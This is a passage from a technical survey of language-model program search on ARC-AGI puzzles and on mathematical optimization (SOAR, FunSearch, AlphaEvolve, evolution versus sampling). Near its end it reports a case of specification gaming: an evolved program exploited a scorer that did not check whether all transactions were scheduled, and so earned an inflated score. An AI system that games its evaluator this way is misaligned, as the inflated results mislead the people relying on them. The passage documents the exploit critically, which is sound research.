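On the training puzzles, the 14-billion-parameter model with 3,000 samples solved 29.3% before training, 34.7% after training on correct programs only, and 36.5% after training on the relabelled mixture. Training a model to revise programs had a larger effect. It raised the full search's score from 34.8% to 42.9%, with the original model still writing the samples.

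The table also shows where the gains on the evaluation puzzles came from. Training a model on its own programs improved it only modestly, by about 5 points on average. Using the programs of all five models, collected over several rounds, added nearly 12 more. The largest model also gained almost 12 points from the pooled programs, so small models weren't just copying large ones. Pourcel and colleagues attribute the gain from pooling to the greater variety of the programs. Two further rounds on the evaluation puzzles themselves, with access to the examples but not the answers, added another 4 points.

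Combining the final searches of all five models raised the score to 52%. At least one program gave the right answer on 57.25% of the puzzles, so selection still lost about 5 points.

SOAR is the clearest test on ARC of combining Sutton's two methods, search and learning. Training used only about 5% as much compute as each search, but much of the benefit came from training on the search results. The gains shrank from round to round, and the programs for solved puzzles became more alike. Models trained to reason also needed far less search. With a single program per puzzle, o3-mini solved 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.25%, both more than any of SOAR's five models solved with 6,000 programs per puzzle before SOAR's training.

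### The drop on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require longer chains of steps, rules that depend on context, and symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. At least two ordinary people solved each one. AI systems scored much lower than on the original puzzles:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Berman | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Pang | 77.1% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 9.9% |
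| Claude Opus 4 | 35.7% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 93.0% | 68.8% |

Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three whether a system used program synthesis, neural networks or both. They infer a fundamental limit in combining known operations. The factors in the table vary more, from 6.6 for GPT-5 to 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, a figure from their own survey. The smaller drop for the newer model suggests that the limit was in the models at the time and is not fundamental.

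Spending more didn't raise the weaker models' scores. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* lists o3 at 6.5% for $0.83 per puzzle and o3-pro, a version that uses more compute, at 4.9% for $7.55.

In the 2025 Kaggle competition, the team NVARC came first with 24.03% on the private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that its entry relied on test-time training and large amounts of synthetic data, not on program search. The second- and third-place teams, which scored 16.53% and 12.64%, also used neural networks to predict the grids. Pang's program search scored 2 points more than NVARC at twenty times the cost, though on a different set of hidden puzzles. When compute was scarce, adjusting a network was a more efficient use of it than writing programs.

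### The same loop with better models

Late in 2025, the company Poetiq built a revision loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model alone solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle, and the loop raised this to 54% at $31 per puzzle. ARC Prize verified the result. The cost doubled a little over five times, so each doubling added about 4.4 percentage points on average.

At that rate, reaching 84.6% would take another seven doublings and cost about $4,000 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think got that score in February 2026 for $13.62 per puzzle. Training explains only part of the improvement, because Deep Think also uses a lot of compute on each puzzle. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Chollet and colleagues examined, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000. But Deep Think used its compute far more effectively than Poetiq's loop used Gemini 3 Pro's.

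Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Imbue, an AI company, ran the same evolutionary loop with the same prompts on three models. It starts from a program that returns the input grid unchanged, and then runs up to 16 rounds of mutation and crossover. These are the results on the public evaluation puzzles:

| Model | Alone | With evolution | Share of failures fixed | Cost per puzzle with evolution |
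|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% | $8.71 |

Evolution fixed a larger share of the strongest model's failures than of the weakest model's, so better models made better use of it. Imbue emphasizes that the weakest model's score nearly tripled, but the strongest model gained little only because it had few puzzles left to solve. Changing the model also helped more than adding evolution. Kimi with evolution only matched Gemini 3 Flash without it, and Flash with evolution remained 27 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro without it. Confluence Labs, which also has language models write programs, claims 97.9% on the same public puzzles at $11.77 per puzzle.

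Imbue had to add some human judgement to the scoring, because a program that fits the examples can still be wrong. In one puzzle, every example has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left, but one test grid has a yellow line and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for red lines fits the examples but fails on the test grids. Imbue therefore based 90% of a program's fitness on the examples, 7% on a language model's opinion of whether the program would work on the test inputs, and 3% on simplicity.

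Repairing programs is less useful when the underlying idea is wrong. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) varied only the procedure around one fixed model, DeepSeek V3.2 with its long reasoning switched off. One direct attempt per puzzle solved 15.5% of the public evaluation puzzles. Having several copies of the model describe possible patterns before another wrote the program raised the score to 57.5%, at $0.25 per puzzle. Removing the step in which the model revised programs using its errors lowered the score by less than a point. But letting the model look for a new pattern when the current one failed added almost 10 points, raising the score to 67.25% at $0.62 per puzzle.

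Moghe and Chin also found that choosing programs by how well they fitted the examples achieved about 95% of the best score possible with those candidates. The system seldom discarded correct programs and failed mostly because it had not found the right rule.

### Genetic, symbolic and gradient-based search

A language model call is slow, so systems that make one at every step can test only a few programs. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (Dyachenko, September 2026) uses the model only at the start. A model with 4 billion parameters suggests programs in a hand-built language of 41 operations. These programs make up 40% of the starting population, which a conventional genetic algorithm then evolves. Each program has 20 slots, and any combination of slots is valid, so random changes can't cause a crash. The system can test up to 1.6 million programs per puzzle, with 8,000 in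 each of 200 generations.

The model's own suggestions solved 2 of 60 puzzles, and the genetic search added 4 more, for a total of 10%. Three other programs fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer. The search solved nothing without the model's suggestions, but Dyachenko ran this comparison only on puzzles that the combined system had solved, and changed the settings along the way.

The 10% is probably too high for another reason. Dyachenko says the puzzles are the first 60 of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, but the codes listed for the solved puzzles, such as 017c7c7b, belong to older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, many of which are in ARC-AGI-2's training set.

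*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, November 2026) presents a solver with no neural network. The solver jointly evolves a way to divide a grid into objects, a program of up to five rules that acts on those objects, and a way to draw the result. With 64 minutes per puzzle on one processor thread, it solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 (27.5%). On ARC-AGI-2 it solved 3 of 120 (2.5%).

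Their experiments show how little extra time helped. They compared runs of 14 and 64 minutes per puzzle:

| Evaluation set | Fitted in 14 minutes | Fitted in 64 minutes | Solved in 14 minutes | Solved in 64 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (400 puzzles) | 146 | 164 | 103 | 110 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (120 puzzles) | 7 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

On ARC-AGI-2, the longer search found three more programs that fitted the examples, but produced no additional correct answers. Among programs that fitted the examples, longer ones were also less likely to solve the puzzle. On the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, 95% of these programs solved the puzzle when they had one rule, compared with 47% when they had four or more. Favole and colleagues note that harder puzzles may need longer programs, so length isn't necessarily the cause.

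Evolution did help, solving 184 of the 400 training puzzles with two minutes per puzzle, while a random search with the same local refinement solved 107. But adding human knowledge helped more than adding time. When the designers added operations that the solver had needed but lacked on a separate set of concept puzzles, its score on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set rose from 73 to 110. Its ARC-AGI-2 score stayed at 3, which fits Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge.

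Both of these solvers had to search by changing a program and seeing what happened. A neural network can be searched better, because calculus shows which way to change each of its numbers, or parameters, to reduce the error. CompressARC, one of the 2025 ARC Prize papers, had already used this on single puzzles. It trains a network of 76,000 parameters from scratch on each puzzle, with no other data, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

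*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, April 2026) applied the method to something closer to a program. The network learns its own small programming language from input-output examples. A program is a sequence of instructions from a learned vocabulary, and a second part of the network carries them out one at a time. During search, each position in the program holds a blend of instructions. The system can therefore adjust all the blends gradually to fit the examples, which ordinary code doesn't allow. As the search goes on, it moves each blend closer to a single instruction.

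In one test, the network trained on examples that shift a list by one to five places and then had to shift lists by six to ten. Its first output was never correct, but gradient search raised its accuracy to 99%. It had learned one instruction for a shift of one place and another for a shift of two, and it combined these to make longer shifts. On a task that required combining two operations it had seen only separately, the score rose from 17% to 91%. More search steps and more starting points improved the results, so the method benefits from compute at test time.

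Macfarlane and colleagues didn't test their gradient search on ARC. The lists had only 20 elements, and the learned language has no conditional branches and no instructions with adjustable values. The researchers name the amount of computation the search needs as a main bottleneck. The results show that gradient search can find new combinations of simple pieces, but not yet that it can solve puzzles as varied as ARC's.

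### Frontier models and interactive puzzles

By the end of 2026, none of these specialized solvers scored close to the best general models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Fourteen months earlier, the best single model had scored 16%.

Part of this rise may come from familiarity with the format. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, and that this can help even on hidden puzzles if they resemble the public ones. They couldn't measure how much it helped.

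ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changed the format to small games without instructions, where players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. At launch, people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

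We can't tell from these scores whether program search works, because they don't show whether the models wrote and ran programs. Chollet's description of a chain of thought as a program in natural language doesn't show this either, since it is an interpretation of how the models reason. Scores also typically level off as a model gets more time to think, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

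More is known about the independent agents on ARC Prize's community leaderboard, several of which do write programs. The agent baseline1 writes a Python model of the game it is playing, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. It scored 99.0% on the public demonstration games for $400 in total. OPINE-World, in which one agent plays while another rewrites the model and tries to find errors in it, scored 78.4% for $1,040.

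Games give program synthesis a better verifier than a handful of fixed examples. Every move produces a new example, and the agent can choose moves that would expose a mistake in its program.

But writing code did not guarantee a high score. DreamTeam also built a program of each game and scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000. An agent that ARC Prize adapted, which had memory and could run code, scored only 5.2%. The entries may use different language models, so we can't tell from the leaderboard whether a higher score comes from a better search or a better model. The developers reported their own scores, on games that anyone can study in advance. ARC Prize also entered an agent with as much human knowledge built in as possible, and it scored 95.3% on the same games.

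## Programs with a graded score in mathematics and optimization, 2023 to 2026

Solutions to many problems in mathematics and engineering get a graded score rather than a pass or fail. For example, a program that packs circles into a square is scored on how well it packs them, and beating the best known score is a discovery. Choosing which program to submit, which limited AlphaCode, is easy here because the highest-scoring program is the best choice, as long as the score measures the right thing.

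A graded score also lets a search build on partial success, as the evolutionary ARC solvers did, but how much this helps depends on the task. If one program in 2ˢ scores at least *s* points, the best of a thousand independent samples scores about 10, and the best of a million about 20. If the model can instead add a point to the best program so far in one try out of 50, a thousand tries reach 20 points, and the score keeps rising at that rate as long as the chance stays the same. But if each further point is half as likely as the last, this method needs about as many tries as independent sampling.

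### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found new results on open problems, including the cap set problem. In the eight-dimensional version, there are 6,561 vectors with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and the task is to choose as many as possible so that no three lie on a line. Three vectors lie on a line if their values in every coordinate are all equal or all different. The search space is around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ in size.

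People wrote a short program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that doesn't complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that gave every vector the same priority. A function's score was the size of the set it produced. Each prompt contained two earlier functions, in order of score, and a request for the next version. Several populations of functions evolved separately, and every four hours the system restarted the worse half of the populations from good functions in the others.

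FunSearch sampled about a million programs to find a set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set this large. If every run sampled a million programs, the search took about 35 million programs per success.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests of FunSearch with parts of the system removed. The tests used a related problem, building a set of 3,003 vectors that helps to construct large cap sets. The full system completed the set in two runs out of five. No run succeeded without evolution (the model saw only the starting prompt) or without the hand-written program around the priority function. When random edits replaced the language model, every run fell at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs, while the full system needed about two million.

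People also contributed between searches. The capacity measures how fast cap sets grow with dimension, and mathematicians already knew it was at least 2.2180. FunSearch first raised this bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it, and restricted the search to symmetric sets, which raised the bound to 2.2202. More than four fifths of the improvement came after they narrowed the search.

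### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that evolves whole files of code instead of a single function. The paper reports that the new system needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. It uses much stronger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, and gives them more context and feedback. It also shifts some of the computation from writing programs to testing them. Testing one program can use about 100 hours of computing, while FunSearch allowed at most 20 minutes on one processor.

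AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. It evolved a program that searches for such methods, and the final version was 15 mutations away from a standard starting program. The multiplication count alone gives the search little guidance because it can only drop from 49 to 48, so the score also included the share of random starting points from which a program reached its lowest count.

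On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems behind these discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

Novikov and colleagues then removed components while keeping the compute budget the same. On the matrix problem, using only a small language model made the results significantly worse. Switching off evolution also made them significantly worse, both on the matrix problem and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. These tests covered two problems with three runs each. The version without evolution repeatedly gave the model the same rudimentary starting program, which may be a worse control than asking for a solution from scratch.

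### Simple sampling on AlphaEvolve's problems

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tried fresh solutions. They took nine of AlphaEvolve's problems and gave each method $20 per problem. One method drew independent samples. Another, which they call sequential sampling, drew a batch of programs and then showed the model a random selection of those that had run successfully, without favouring high scores. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Four of the problems show how much the results varied:

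| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

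AlphaEvolve remained far ahead on the kissing number, but it probably had a much larger budget. On the problems where the simple methods caught up with AlphaEvolve, they had the advantage of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

The last row is the most informative, because reformulating the problem helped far more there than changing the search method. AlphaEvolve had lowered the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every other method stopped at the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

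Hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes advice to put larger circles near the centre and the names of suitable optimization routines. The system reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one with a minimal prompt. A system can therefore look more efficient because its designers put more hints in the prompt.

### Evolution and sampling with the same number of tokens

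*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches over search strategies as well as programs. When progress stalls, a language model rewrites the rules for choosing and changing programs. EvoX beat earlier systems on most of nearly 200 tasks. Its median score on 172 programming problems was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best competing open system. Each open system ran for 100 iterations, but an iteration takes more compute in some systems than in others.

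In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens evolutionary search and independent sampling use per program. They replayed 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all using the small model gpt-5-mini, and compared them with 8,000 independent samples per task. OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, used an average of 23,000 tokens per program, EvoX 27,000 and AdaEvolve 34,000. An independent sample used only 4,000 to 6,000, because its prompt contained no earlier programs. Comparing the methods at the same number of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as much compute as independent sampling.

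With equal tokens, evolution led independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Independent sampling was also clearly behind on this problem in the $20 experiment. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good Heilbronn program keeps improving it for a long time, while on the other tasks a fresh sample is almost as good as an edit.

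Independent sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end. The last doubling of samples raised the score by 0.00% on circle packing, 1.37% on Heilbronn and 3.63% on a task about sending data between cloud servers. Evolution was still improving, so a larger budget would probably have widened its lead. But its gains shrink too, and *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) reports that most of the improvement in evolutionary runs comes early. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), EvoX did best on one scheduling task when its full budget was split into 32 separate runs of 60 steps, although each run could have had 200 steps.

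A lead of a few percent can matter in mathematics. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record beat the previous one by less than 0.1%. By comparison, independent sampling from gpt-5-mini scored roughly 2.53, about 4% behind two of the evolutionary systems. More samples had stopped improving that score, so evolution was what raised a mediocre packing to one close to the record. However, independent sampling from Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 in the $20 experiment. The prompts and budgets differed, but a stronger model seems to have closed most of the gap without evolution.

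*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a result more favourable to evolution on programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 programs per run, evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few samples. However, the experiment set the budget in programs rather than tokens, so evolution probably used more tokens.

### Revising programs without an archive

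Evolutionary systems revise programs and also keep an archive of earlier ones to show the model. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, separated the effects of revision and the archive. They used 40 problems from AtCoder's heuristic contests, such as planning a patrol route for a camera car, where a perfect answer is infeasible and better programs score more points. Each search used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of 600,000 tokens per problem. Xu and colleagues recorded their predictions before running the experiment.

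| Search | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 96 | 1426 |
| Evolution with an archive (ShinkaEvolve) | 27 | 1402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1458 |
| Tree of revisions (AIDE) | 47 | 1429 |
| Short chains of six programs, each from scratch | 54 | 1560 |
| Short chains, most of them starting from the best program (FlashEvolve) | 41 | 1542 |

Short chains of revisions scored 133 points higher than independent samples and 158 points higher than archive-based evolution. Starting from the best program so far made no clear difference. The archive made every prompt longer, so archive-based evolution tested fewer programs, and it also gained less from each one. In a separate comparison, it scored 108 points lower than FlashEvolve even with twice the tokens.

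Xu and colleagues used their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve. Revision had a smaller advantage elsewhere. On two other sets of problems, FlashEvolve's lead over independent sampling was too small to be certain. With Gemini 3 Flash, all five searches they tried finished within 42 points of one another.

Changing the model had a larger effect. Under a more lenient scoring rule, independent sampling scored 1431 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1578 with GPT-5.2 and 1843 with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's score was 179 points higher than that of the best search with Claude. The comparison is rough, because the models ran in separate batches and their training data may have included different amounts of material about these contests. But it is consistent with the circle-packing results, where a better model also made up for a simpler search.

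### Scores that are cheap to compute and hard to game

These methods work on a wide range of subjects. At Google, AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules in a simulator using records of past workloads, then tested the best one on newer workloads. In use, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise go unused.

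But these searches need someone to supply a score. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a program with one isolated part to evolve. They considered theorem proving out of scope because it was unclear how to score partial progress. That limit has since weakened. Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open mathematical theorems. But AlphaEvolve still needs an automatic evaluator, which Novikov and colleagues call its main limitation because it excludes work that requires experiments by hand.

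The score also has to capture everything people want, because a search can find programs that exploit whatever it leaves out. *Evolution or Illusion?* documents this in a task to order 100 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. The scorer checked that the order was valid for the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them. One of AdaEvolve's programs scheduled only one transaction and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result.

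This exploit appeared in two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs, so a researcher who ran the system once would probably have missed it. Evolution made the problem worse by building on the programs with the highest scores. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the exploit. When Oved and colleagues later accepted only programs that scheduled every transaction, AdaEvolve's best score fell from five times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times.
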